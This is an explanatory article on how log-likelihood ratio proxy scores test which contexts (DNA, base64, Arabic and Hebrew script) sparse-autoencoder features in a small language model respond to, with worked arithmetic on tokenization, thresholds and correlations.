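# Log-likelihood ratio scores for finding which tokens a language-model feature responds to

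## Features, tokens and likelihood ratios

Researchers use log-likelihood ratio scores to test a guess about what a feature in a language model responds to. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal activations that is active at some points in a text and inactive at others. A researcher who suspects that a feature responds to Arabic script can score each point in a text by how much more probable the characters there are in Arabic script than in the data as a whole, then check whether the feature is active where the score is high. The procedure comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that applied it to four features of a very small model.

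### Tokens and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, divides the text before the model runs, and it splits rarer strings into several tokens. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the tokenizer splits "Pattern" into "P" and "attern", and the Arabic letter ث into two bytes, neither of which is a character by itself. It is therefore not always obvious from such a token alone whether it should count as Arabic.

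In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. At every position it produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of the token that comes next. Information about the context improves these predictions. For example, if the preceding text is a DNA sequence, the next token is very likely some combination of A, C, G and T, so a model that detects DNA sequences will predict it better.

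*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token at each layer. In an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately), each entry of the vector is the output of one neuron, so an obvious way to interpret the model is to look at what each neuron responds to. But neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because most features are absent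 most of the time.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector x and computes, for each feature i in a large dictionary, a single number:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, b and cᵢ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector from the features that came out above zero, where dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i:

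x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ(x). The penalty pushes most of them to zero, leaving a few active features that together approximate the original vector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. The largest dictionary held about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token. This average count is called L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with the wrong L0 fails to separate the model's underlying features.

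The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and a feature is "active on" a token when fᵢ(x) is above zero for the activation vector at that token's position. The token may not have caused the activation by itself, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector can depend on everything before it. For example, a feature can be active on the token "CAT" in a sentence about animals but not in the middle of a genome. Text after the token cannot affect the activation. For this reason, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked their test texts for copying by looking for shared strings that end at the activating token.

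### The model and dictionary of 2023

Bricken and colleagues used about the simplest language model that has the problem, a transformer with one attention block followed by one MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages, stored the MLP activation vectors, and trained SAEs of several sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on roughly 8 billion of those vectors. Most of their analysis concerns a run labelled A/1, which had 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. A/1/3450 is feature 3450 of that run, and the letter A identifies the transformer. They also trained a second transformer, B, from a different random starting point to see whether similar features would appear.

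An advantage of using a one-layer model is that a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear, so the researchers could calculate what a feature does to the output as well as observe when it is active. The dictionary was far from a complete account of the layer. Of the 4,096 features, 168 never activated in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. Replacing the MLP's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, though the researchers advised readers to treat this figure with considerable caution.

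An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately using few active features, so a feature need not correspond to a concept a person would recognise. Features are interpreted only after training.

### Why top examples do not test a hypothesis

To interpret a feature, researchers usually start by running the model over a large body of text, sorting the tokens by the feature's activation and reading the passages at the top. If the top twenty passages are all in Arabic, a natural guess is that the feature responds to Arabic script. This guess is a context hypothesis, a claim about the kind of text in which the feature is active.

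The list that suggested the hypothesis is poor evidence for it because it covers only the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines their weaker activations. A feature could respond strongly to Arabic and weakly to several unrelated things, and its top twenty activations would look the same as if it responded only to Arabic.

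The list also leaves out every token on which the feature is off. A feature whose top examples are all Arabic might be off on most Arabic text. Tian and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They gave a language model fifteen examples on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating examples, so the gaps are mostly due to the features and not to poorly matched texts. Reading the top examples would not have revealed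 these gaps.

A proper test needs two quantities:

- Specificity is the share of the tokens with the feature on where the context is present, P(context | feature on).
- Sensitivity is the share of the tokens in the context where the feature is on, P(feature on | context).

Interpretability researchers use "specificity" to mean what statisticians call precision, or positive predictive value. In statistics and medicine, specificity is the share of *negative* cases that a test correctly leaves negative, P(feature off | context absent). Sensitivity, also called recall, has its ordinary meaning. For rare contexts, the two kinds of specificity can differ greatly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues, or 1,300 in a million. If a feature is on for 2,000 tokens in that million, 1,000 of them Arabic, its sensitivity is 1,000/1,300, or 77%. Its specificity in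 the interpretability sense is 50%, which is poor, because half the tokens that activate it are not Arabic. Its specificity in the medical sense is 997,700/998,700, or 99.9%.

Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity because they were mainly worried about polysemanticity. A feature that is active only in one rare kind of text cannot be a mixture of unrelated things, even if it is inactive on some of that text. Low sensitivity is often not a sign of a problem in their dictionary, because several features may each respond to part of the same context.

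Computing either quantity requires knowing, for millions of tokens, whether the context is present, and that is too many to label by hand. Bricken and colleagues therefore picked contexts that a simple program can recognise from the characters: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They said they chose these features because they are easy to analyse. A context such as text about fantasy games can't be defined this way. A year later, Templeton and colleagues studied much more abstract features, concluded that the technique does not generalise to them, and had a language model rate the text instead.

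### The likelihood ratio

Even in easy cases, characters seldom show for certain what kind of text they come from. "CAT" could be part of a DNA sequence or the word "cat" in capitals. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another.

Suppose a passage is either DNA or ordinary prose, and its next three letters are CAT. If we model DNA as a random string of the letters A, C, G and T, this triplet has probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. Suppose its probability in prose is 1/6,400, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The likelihood ratio of DNA to prose is then 1/64 divided by 1/6,400, which is 100, and its base-10 logarithm is 2.

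A ratio of 100 does not make DNA a hundred times more probable than prose, since DNA may have been very improbable to begin with. Bayes' rule supplies the connection. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

Writing the same equation for a rival H′ and dividing one by the other removes P(E):

P(H | E) / P(H′ | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)] × [P(H) / P(H′)].

The left side is the odds of H against H′ after the evidence. The right side is the likelihood ratio times the odds before the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood ratio is how much the evidence shifts the log odds.

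If the odds of DNA start at 1 to 1,000, the base-10 log odds are −3. The triplet CAT adds 2, which brings them to −1, or odds of 1 to 10 (a probability of about 9%). Another triplet with the same likelihood ratio brings them to +1, or odds of 10 to 1 (about 91%). A ratio below 1 lowers the log odds. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, three observations with ratios of 1/2, 4 and 2 add −1, +2 and +1 to the base-2 log odds, which turns even odds into 4 to 1.

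Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant, reports in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing used this arithmetic for codebreaking in 1940 and 1941. Turing called the multiplier the "factor in favour of a hypothesis". Its logarithm is now called "weight of evidence", a term the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used in 1878. Turing also gave it a unit, the ban, for logarithms to base 10. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states as a theorem that the log factors of separate pieces of evidence add up if the pieces are statistically independent under H and also under its negation. Neighbouring tokens in real text rarely meet this condition.

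### A ratio against the whole dataset

The example pitted DNA against prose. Bricken and colleagues use a different denominator. Their score, here called the proxy score because it stands in for the context hypothesis, is

log [P(s | context) / P(s)],

where s is a string of text ending at the token in question and P(s) is its probability in the data as a whole. "The data as a whole" includes whatever share of it belongs to the context. They chose a logarithmic scale on an intuition about training: features add linearly to the logits, so training should favour activations that track log-likelihoods.

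Good keeps this quantity apart from the weight of evidence and calls it the amount of information concerning H that E provides. The weight of evidence for H against H′ is the difference between their two amounts of information. Bayes' rule also gives the new ratio a direct reading, because

P(s | context) / P(s) = P(context | s) / P(context).

It is the factor by which the string multiplies the *probability* of the context, where the ratio against a rival multiplies the *odds*. Since no probability exceeds 1, the factor can never exceed 1/P(context). In the example, if the data consist of nothing but DNA and prose in the proportion 1 to 1,000, the two ratios develop like this:

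| Text so far | Ratio against prose | Ratio against all data | Probability of DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| one triplet | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| two triplets | 10,000 | 910 | 91% |

The right-hand ratio can approach 1,001 but not pass it. For Arabic script, at 0.13% of tokens, the ceiling is about 770.

For many purposes, the choice of denominator makes little difference. Let p be the context's share of the data and L the likelihood ratio against everything outside the context. The ratio against the whole dataset is then L / (pL + 1 − p), which increases with L and equals 1 exactly when L does. Both ratios therefore rank strings in the same order, and their logarithms change sign at the same point. Using P(s) as the denominator is more convenient because one estimate of the whole distribution works for every context, so there is no need to model all non-Arabic text,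 for example.

A positive score means only that the string is more probable in the context than in the data at large. After one triplet in the table, the ratio is 91, which gives a strongly positive score, but the passage is still ten times more likely to be prose. The ceiling and the matching order are guaranteed only for exact probabilities. In practice, researchers approximate P(s | context) and P(s) separately, with rather crude models of text, so the two approximations may be inconsistent with each other.

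## How the score is computed from two probabilities

To compute the proxy score, one chooses a string s and estimates two probabilities, P(s | context) and P(s). Bricken and colleagues describe their method in an appendix called "Feature Proxies". They estimate P(s) the same way for every context, but for P(s | context) they use one method for base64 and DNA and another for scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew.

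The logarithms below are natural logarithms, measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7. The worked examples use assumed but plausible token frequencies.

### The data as a whole

For P(s), Bricken and colleagues use the unigram distribution, which is the frequency of each token in the data, ignoring its neighbours. They multiply the frequencies of the tokens in the string:

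P(s) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₖ)

If "CAT" and "GG" each make up one token in a million, the string "CATGG", split into those two tokens, has an estimated probability of 10⁻¹². The method takes little computation because it needs only one count for each vocabulary entry. But it gives a sentence the same probability as the same tokens in shuffled order, which causes several of the problems below.

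### Base64 and DNA as random characters

For base64, Bricken and colleagues treat a string s as random, with probability 1/64 for each of the 64 permitted characters (a–z, A–Z, 0–9, + and /) and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other character. P(s | base64) is the product of the probabilities of the characters in s. For DNA, the letters A, T, C and G each have probability 1/4. The researchers also found this approach helpful for hexadecimal and binary strings, but did not use those scores in the paper.

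Both probabilities are products, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token. A token with n permitted characters and frequency p contributes

−n ln 64 − ln p for base64, and −n ln 4 − ln p for DNA.

Each character lowers the score by 4.16 nats for base64 and 1.39 nats for DNA, while the token's rarity raises it. An n-character base64 token scores positive by itself when its frequency is below 64⁻ⁿ. This threshold falls 64-fold with each additional character. The last column of this table gives the threshold as a count in 100 billion tokens, the amount of text the model was trained on.

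| Characters in the token | Scores positive if rarer than | Count in 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 64 | 1.6 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 4,096 | 24 million |
| 3 | 1 in 262,144 | 380,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 17 million | 6,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 69 billion | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 in 281 trillion | 0.0004 |

Short tokens are too easily counted as base64. Bricken and colleagues mention "fr", which could be part of a base64 string but is also a common abbreviation for French. If "fr" makes up one token in 100,000, it scores +3.2 for base64, even when it marks the language of a web page.

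Long tokens can hardly ever get a positive score. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new one. An eight-character token is therefore in the vocabulary because it is common, but it would have to be almost nonexistent to score above zero. For example, one of the three base64 features in A/1 responds particularly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. At a frequency of one in 10 million, this token scores −17.2.

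A few ordinary base64 tokens before "ICAgICAg" can offset its negative contribution. A two-character token with a frequency of one in a million contributes +5.5, so four of them are enough. But a heavily indented file encoded in base64 may contain "ICAgICAg" several times in a row, and each repetition subtracts another 17 nats. The score can therefore be strongly negative in the middle of text that is clearly base64. The numerator is too low because it treats encoded spaces as random characters, and their true probability within base64 is far above 64⁻⁸.

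The base64 score is also positive for other unusual strings that use the same characters. Bricken and colleagues noticed this with hexadecimal, which uses only the digits and the letters A to F. A hexadecimal token such as "3F", with a probability of one in 100,000, scores +3.2, the same as "fr". Under a model of hexadecimal with probability 1/16 per character, it would score +6.0, so a direct comparison between the two hypotheses would favour hexadecimal. The proxy score doesn't include this comparison because its denominator is the token's probability in the whole dataset. DNA strings can also score positive for base64. For example, "CAT", at one in a million, scores +1.3 because the token is rare and base64 permits capital letters.

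### Why DNA needs two tokens

For DNA, the same "CAT" scores

−3 × 1.39 + 13.82 = +9.7.

"CAT" would score positive at any frequency below 1/64, and very few tokens are more common than that. The calculation doesn't use the surrounding text, so "CAT" at the start of a headline about a cat show gets the same +9.7 as "CAT" in a genome. Bricken and colleagues therefore always computed the DNA score on groups of at least two tokens.

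A second token is usually enough to tell whether "CAT" is part of a DNA sequence. In the headline, the token before "CAT" might be a line break. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ under the DNA model and perhaps 1/100 in the data, so it contributes −18.4, and the pair scores −8.8. If the token before "CAT" is "GG", it contributes +11.0, and the pair scores +20.7.

The problem is smaller in running text than the example suggests, because tokens often include the space before a word, as the " P" of " Pattern" does in the model of Bricken and colleagues. If the tokenizer also has a token " CAT", its space is outside the DNA alphabet, so the token scores −13.4 at a frequency of one in a million.

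The space can make the score miss real DNA, though, because people often write DNA in triplets separated by spaces. Bricken and colleagues found that the space in "TGG AGT" made the score negative although the text was DNA. If " AGT" is a single token, it would have to occur less than once in 600 billion tokens to score positive by itself. Adding more triplets doesn't help, since each brings its own space. The score also misses sequences with punctuation or marks for missing bases, so the feature can correctly respond to text that the score doesn't count as DNA.

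### Scripts and Bayes' rule

Random characters would be a poor model of Arabic, whose letters have very unequal frequencies. Bricken and colleagues avoid modelling them by using the equivalent ratio from Bayes' rule, P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Its logarithm is

score = ln P(Arabic | s) − ln P(Arabic).

P(s) does not appear, so the script scores don't depend on the unigram model. A program can usually determine whether a string is Arabic from its characters, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks of numbers. Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string is from those blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise.

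Some tokens are only part of a character. When the string is a single token of this kind, the researchers take a random sample of its occurrences and use the fraction that belong to Arabic. They estimate P(Arabic) by applying the same procedure to a random sample of the dataset. With their figure of 0.13% for the share of Arabic tokens, the possible scores are as follows:

| String | Estimated probability of Arabic | Score |
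|---|---|---|
| only Arabic characters | 1 | +6.6 |
| a byte used in Arabic half the time (assumed) | 0.5 | +6.0 |
| a byte used in Arabic 1% of the time (assumed) | 0.01 | +2.0 |
| a byte used in Arabic 0.13% of the time | 0.0013 | 0 |
| any complete character from outside the Arabic blocks | 10⁻¹⁰ | −16.4 |

Apart from the split characters, the score takes only two values, which makes it nearly a yes/no detector of Arabic characters. A single Arabic letter and a full page of Arabic both get the maximum score of 6.6, so the score cannot be used to test whether a feature becomes more active as an Arabic passage goes on.

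The detector doesn't count spaces, full stops and many other marks as Arabic, because several scripts share them and they are outside the Arabic blocks. In an Arabic sentence, the score drops from +6.6 to −16.4 at each separate space and then returns to +6.6. Where the tokenizer joins a space to the letters after it, the whole token scores −16.4. A person would call all of these tokens part of an Arabic sentence, so a feature that stays active through the spaces will look less specific to Arabic than it is. Bricken and colleagues think that shared characters account for much of the apparent mismatch among strong activations of their Hebrew feature.

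When a character is split into bytes, a byte can have a positive score even if most of its occurrences are outside Arabic. For example, a byte scores +2.0 if 1% of its occurrences are in Arabic.

### Which string to score

Bricken and colleagues compute the score for different strings that end at a given token (the token alone, the token and the one before it, and so on) and keep the highest score. They do this because a feature's activation may depend on the preceding tokens as well as the current one.

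For base64 and DNA there is a short way to do this, because the terms add up. Let rₙ be the contribution of token n and Cₙ the highest score of any string that ends there. The best string either starts at token n or extends the best string that ended at the previous token, so

Cₙ = rₙ + max(Cₙ₋₁, 0).

With the two-token minimum for DNA, the score is rₙ + Cₙ₋₁. Here is how the score changes over a short sequence that follows non-DNA text. Each DNA token accounts for one in a million tokens, line breaks for one in 100, and "The" for one in 1,000.

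| Token | Own contribution | DNA score |
|---|---|---|
| line break | −18.4 | negative |
| CAT | +9.7 | −8.8 |
| GG | +11.0 | +20.7 |
| TAC | +9.7 | +30.4 |
| line break | −18.4 | +11.9 |
| The | −40.5 | −28.6 |

The score lags at both the start and the end of a DNA sequence. "CAT" belongs to the sequence but scores negative, and the line break after the sequence scores positive. Counting line breaks as DNA is reasonable within a long genome printed over many lines, but not at the genome's end. The appendix gives no maximum length for the strings, and without one a long sequence affects the scores of the text after it. Twenty tokens like "CAT" give a score of 193. If the next token is " the", its four characters outside the DNA alphabet subtract only about 89, so it would still count as DNA.

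Statisticians know the formula for Cₙ as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method for detecting that a stream of measurements has changed. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) write it with likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms, multiplying the new ratio at each step by the previous value or by 1, whichever is larger. CUSUM tests the hypothesis that the stream switched from one known distribution to another at some unknown earlier point. This hypothesis suits DNA and base64 fairly well because they tend to come in uninterrupted blocks. If the distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any procedure with the same rate of false alarms.

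For scripts, taking the highest score matters only when the tokenizer splits a character. The Arabic letter ث consists of the bytes D8 and AB. Scored alone, AB gets a score that depends on its sampled fraction. Scored together with D8, it completes an Arabic letter and correctly gets +6.6. But the Cyrillic letter Ы consists of the bytes D0 and AB. If the tokenizer splits this letter too, the two bytes together score −16.4 for Arabic, while AB alone may score +2.0. Taking the highest score then keeps +2.0, although D0 shows that the character is Cyrillic.

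### How often a high score occurs by chance

Choosing the highest of several scores can only raise the result. The size of this bias has a simple limit under ideal conditions, which are that background tokens are independent and that both models assign probabilities summing to 1 over the same set of tokens. Write q(t) for the probability of token t in the context. The average likelihood ratio on background text is then

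Σ p(t) × q(t)/p(t) = Σ q(t) = 1.

A lemma in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that if this average is at most 1, the largest running sum of log ratios exceeds h with probability at most e⁻ʰ. Because the tokens are independent, the same bound holds when the terms are added backwards from a given token.

A threshold of h = 6.9 therefore lets through at most one background token in 1,000. Bricken and colleagues compared scores with activations over 40 million tokens, so up to about 40,000 background tokens could pass this threshold. A context as common as Arabic script would have only about 52,000 real tokens in the same sample. To expect fewer than one background token to pass, h has to be above 17.5. At a threshold of zero, the limit is e⁰ = 1, so every background token could pass.

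Biologists face the same difficulty when they search a database for sequences that resemble a given one, since the program reports the best match among a great many. Their solution, which *The sequence alignment problem* summarises, is to work out how high the best score would be by chance. If the two sequences have lengths m and n, the probability of a best score of at least x is approximately

1 − exp(−K m n e^(−λx)),

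where K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system and on how common each letter is. Users of such programs see an "E-value", the number of matches at least this good that they should expect from random data. Users of CUSUM similarly set the threshold by deciding how long they want to go, on average, between false alarms.

Bricken and colleagues instead divided the DNA scores at zero. They had some justification, because the scores fell into two well-separated groups and few tokens were close enough to zero for the exact threshold to matter. A threshold of zero is harder to defend for base64, where no two-token rule applies and an isolated "fr" is enough for a positive score.

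### Tokens that are not independent

The unigram product assumes that tokens are independent, which they aren't in real text. For example, a tokenizer might always split a five-letter name into the same two tokens, each making up one in 100,000 tokens of text and occurring nowhere else. The true probability of the pair is about 10⁻⁵, but the product is 10⁻¹⁰. Using the product instead of the true probability raises the name's score for base64 by 11.5 nats, from −9.3 to +2.2.

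Assuming that tokens are independent has a still larger effect inside the contexts being tested. "CATGGTAC", the sequence in the table above, has a probability of 4⁻⁸, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, under the DNA model. If DNA makes up one part in 100,000 of the data, the string's probability in the data as a whole is at least about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unigram product is 10⁻¹⁸, which is 150 million times lower. It is so low because the unigram model gives each new piece of DNA as low a probability as the first, even though one piece makes the next quite likely.

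The likelihood ratio against the whole dataset cannot exceed 1/P(context), so the maximum score in this example is ln 100,000, or 11.5. The calculated score of 30.4 exceeds this maximum, and it would rise by about 10 nats with each further token. A high DNA score is still good evidence of DNA, but its size mostly reflects the length of the sequence so far. One shouldn't convert it into a probability.

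Some combinations of tokens are impossible. Bricken and colleagues point out that in base64 the token "8" is never followed by the token "9", because the tokenizer would have merged them into "89". So even in a random base64 string, a single-digit token is never followed by another single-digit token. The unigram product still gives "8" followed by "9" the probability p(8) × p(9). According to *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), the correct distribution puts all of a text's probability on the one token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it, and gives every other sequence zero.

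A model that gives some probability to sequences the tokenizer cannot produce gives too little to the sequences it can. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in language models and define Z as the probability that a sequence drawn from the model is one the tokenizer could produce. Restricting the model to such sequences divides the probability of each by Z, and they prove that this improves the model's fit by exactly −log Z. The same correction would lower every proxy score that uses the unigram product. Suppose that one in ten neighbouring pairs drawn from the unigram distribution is impossible. A ten-token string has nine such pairs, so Z is roughly 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and the scores are about 1 nat too high, which is small compared with the 19 nats in the DNA example.

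### Characters above, tokens below

For base64 and DNA, the numerator and denominator are probabilities of slightly different events. For "CAT", the numerator is the probability that the next three *characters* of a random DNA sequence are C, A and T, while the denominator is the probability that the next *token* in the data is "CAT". The token's frequency leaves out cases where the same three characters begin a longer token or are spread over two tokens, so the denominator is too small and the score is too high.

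The numerators can sum to more than 1, so they are not a probability distribution over tokens. The single letters A, T, C and G have probability 1/4 each, for a total of 1. If the vocabulary also contains all 16 two-letter combinations, at 1/16 each, the total is 2. If it also contains 40 of the 64 triplets, at 1/64 each, the total is about 2.6. Dividing each numerator by this total would make them sum to 1 and lower the score by about 1 nat per token.

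This has little effect on the score of a DNA token that contributes 10 nats, but it affects the limit on chance results. The average likelihood ratio on background text is now 2.6 instead of 1, so the lemma no longer guarantees that scores above h are rarer than e⁻ʰ. The script scores don't have this problem, because Bayes' rule has removed both the character model and the token model from them.

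A consistent version would compare characters with characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to obtain character probabilities from a token-based model by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the string. It also gives an example of what can happen when one confuses tokens with characters. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt already ends with the space, the probability of "one" is 5 × 10⁻⁷, although the full text is the same.

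The difference is usually small in everyday use of language models. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the full sums for several models and datasets. Leaving out the alternative sequences changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though the gap was larger for text containing long, complex words. But those models gave the alternatives little probability because they had learned from their training data which tokens follow which. A unigram distribution ignores the preceding tokens, so the 0.5% figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

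### The floor of 10⁻¹⁰

The probability for characters outside a context is the only number in the calculation that isn't based on a measurement or a model. It has to be above zero, because otherwise a single such character would make the score minus infinity. It makes the character probabilities for base64 sum to slightly more than 1, but the excess is negligible.

For scripts, any floor below 0.0013 gives non-Arabic text a negative score, so the choice of floor doesn't affect results that use only the sign. It does change the size of the negative scores. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, a space would get −7.2 instead of −16.4. An average or correlation calculated from the raw scores would therefore depend partly on an arbitrary constant. Bricken and colleagues avoided this for Arabic by thresholding the scores at zero before calculating the correlation.

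For DNA and base64, the floor also affects the sign of the score, because a stray character subtracts from a running total. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the line break in the earlier example subtracts 18.4 nats, and two DNA tokens are enough to keep the score above zero. At 10⁻⁶ it subtracts 9.2 nats, which one token can offset. At 10⁻²⁰ it subtracts 41.4 nats, which takes five tokens like "CAT" to offset. A lower floor therefore requires a longer stretch of DNA before an interruption is scored as part of it.

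## Comparing the score with a feature's activations

Once every token in a sample has both a proxy score and an activation, researchers can check how well the two agree. Bricken and colleagues used a histogram of the activations, the same histogram weighted by activation, and a correlation coefficient, all of which are affected by errors in the score.

### Activations split by score

The histogram sorts the tokens on which a feature is active into bins by activation and colours each bar by the tokens' proxy scores. The Arabic score is nearly binary, so the coloured part of a bar shows what share of the tokens at that activation are Arabic, which is the feature's specificity at that level.

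For the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, the overall specificity is 81%. It is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where the activation is above 5. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training data, so a feature unrelated to script would have a specificity of about 0.13% at every activation level. The overall specificity is about 620 times as high as that. At the weakest activations it is still about 190 times as high, even though most of those activations are on text that isn't Arabic.

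The overall figure of 81% depends a lot on the number of weak activations. Ignoring activations below some small cutoff would raise it without changing how the feature responds to Arabic, so the specificity at each activation level is more informative than the overall figure.

The histogram doesn't show the Arabic tokens on which the feature is off. A feature active on only 1% of Arabic text, and on nothing else, would have a perfect histogram. Strong activations can also be hard to see because they are usually much rarer than weak ones.

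### Weighting by activation

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran into the second problem in *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron, 3b:379, seemed to detect curves of a particular orientation. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation, or no curve. The strongest activations were reliably on curves. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and strong activations were too rare to see on a plot of the whole distribution.

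The researchers also decided not to report precision and recall. Clear curves are rare, and the neuron is off or weakly active on the vast majority of images, so a small rate of labelling errors among those images could largely determine the recall figure.

Cammarata and colleagues instead multiplied each activation level by its probability. The plot's total area is the neuron's average activation (its expected value), and each bar shows how much its level contributes to that average. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers argued that this weighting gives a reasonable estimate of importance because the activation roughly measures how much the neuron influences the rest of the network.

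Bricken and colleagues drew the same plot for the Arabic feature and found that most of its total activation comes from Arabic text. Weighting tokens by their activation can change the percentage considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature has an activation of 0.5 on 230 tokens and 6 on another 770. If 25% of the first group and 98% of the second are Arabic, then 81% of the active tokens are Arabic, but 96% of the total activation is on Arabic tokens.

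The weighting assumes that doubling the activation doubles the effect, which is nearly true in a one-layer model. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues say that the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics.

An expected value plot is a poor way to look for a second meaning, because the weighting makes weak activations almost disappear. A clean plot shows that a feature's other uses contribute little to its total activation, but they may still exist. Like the histogram, the plot also leaves out tokens on which the feature is off, because they contribute nothing to the average.

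### The correlation

The Pearson correlation includes the tokens on which the feature is off. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues thresholded the proxy at zero and found a correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activations over 40 million tokens.

To see what this number measures, let y be 1 where the proxy is positive and 0 elsewhere, and let a be the activation. The correlation is the covariance of a and y divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the context is rare and the feature is usually off, this is approximately

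r ≈ √(W × U),

where

- W is the share of the feature's total squared activation that falls on tokens in the context, and
- U is the square of the average activation in the context, divided by the average squared activation there (both averages include zeros).

For a feature that is either off or active at one fixed level, W is the specificity and U is the sensitivity, so the correlation is their geometric mean. Correctly staying off on ordinary text barely raises the correlation. This is useful for rare contexts, where plain accuracy would be misleading. For example, a detector that never reports Arabic is right on 99.87% of tokens.

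When a feature's activations vary, its correlation with a proxy can be below 1 even if the feature makes no mistakes. For example, a feature might be active on every Arabic token and nowhere else, with an activation of 2 on half of them and 10 on the other half. Its specificity and sensitivity are both 100%, but U is 36/52, so its correlation with a yes-or-no proxy is only 0.83. The activation might vary because it tracks something real, such as how predictable the next character is, but this variation would lower the correlation just as errors do.

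The correlation puts a lower limit on sensitivity, because r² is never larger than U and U is never larger than the sensitivity. A correlation of 0.74 therefore means that the feature is active on at least 55%, and possibly much more, of the tokens the proxy counts as Arabic.

A sample of 40 million tokens leaves little sampling error, but it doesn't correct a biased proxy. The correlation also can't show whether a disagreement comes from a flaw in the feature or in the proxy. Finding out requires looking at the tokens on which they disagree.

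### Four features and their disagreements

Bricken and colleagues examined four features closely. The last column of this table gives each feature's correlation with its closest match in a dictionary from the second model, transformer B.

| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Other features for the context | Correlation with match in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | none | 0.92 |
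| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | A/1/3134, A/1/3399, A/1/1466 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | A/1/1016 | 0.92 |
| base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | A/1/2364, A/1/1544 | 0.85 |

Most disagreements between the DNA feature and the proxy are errors in the proxy. Bricken and colleagues drew random examples at four activation levels, including zero, with the proxy positive in some and negative in others. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature correctly indicated DNA. The proxy usually missed it because of a space or another character besides A, C, G and T.

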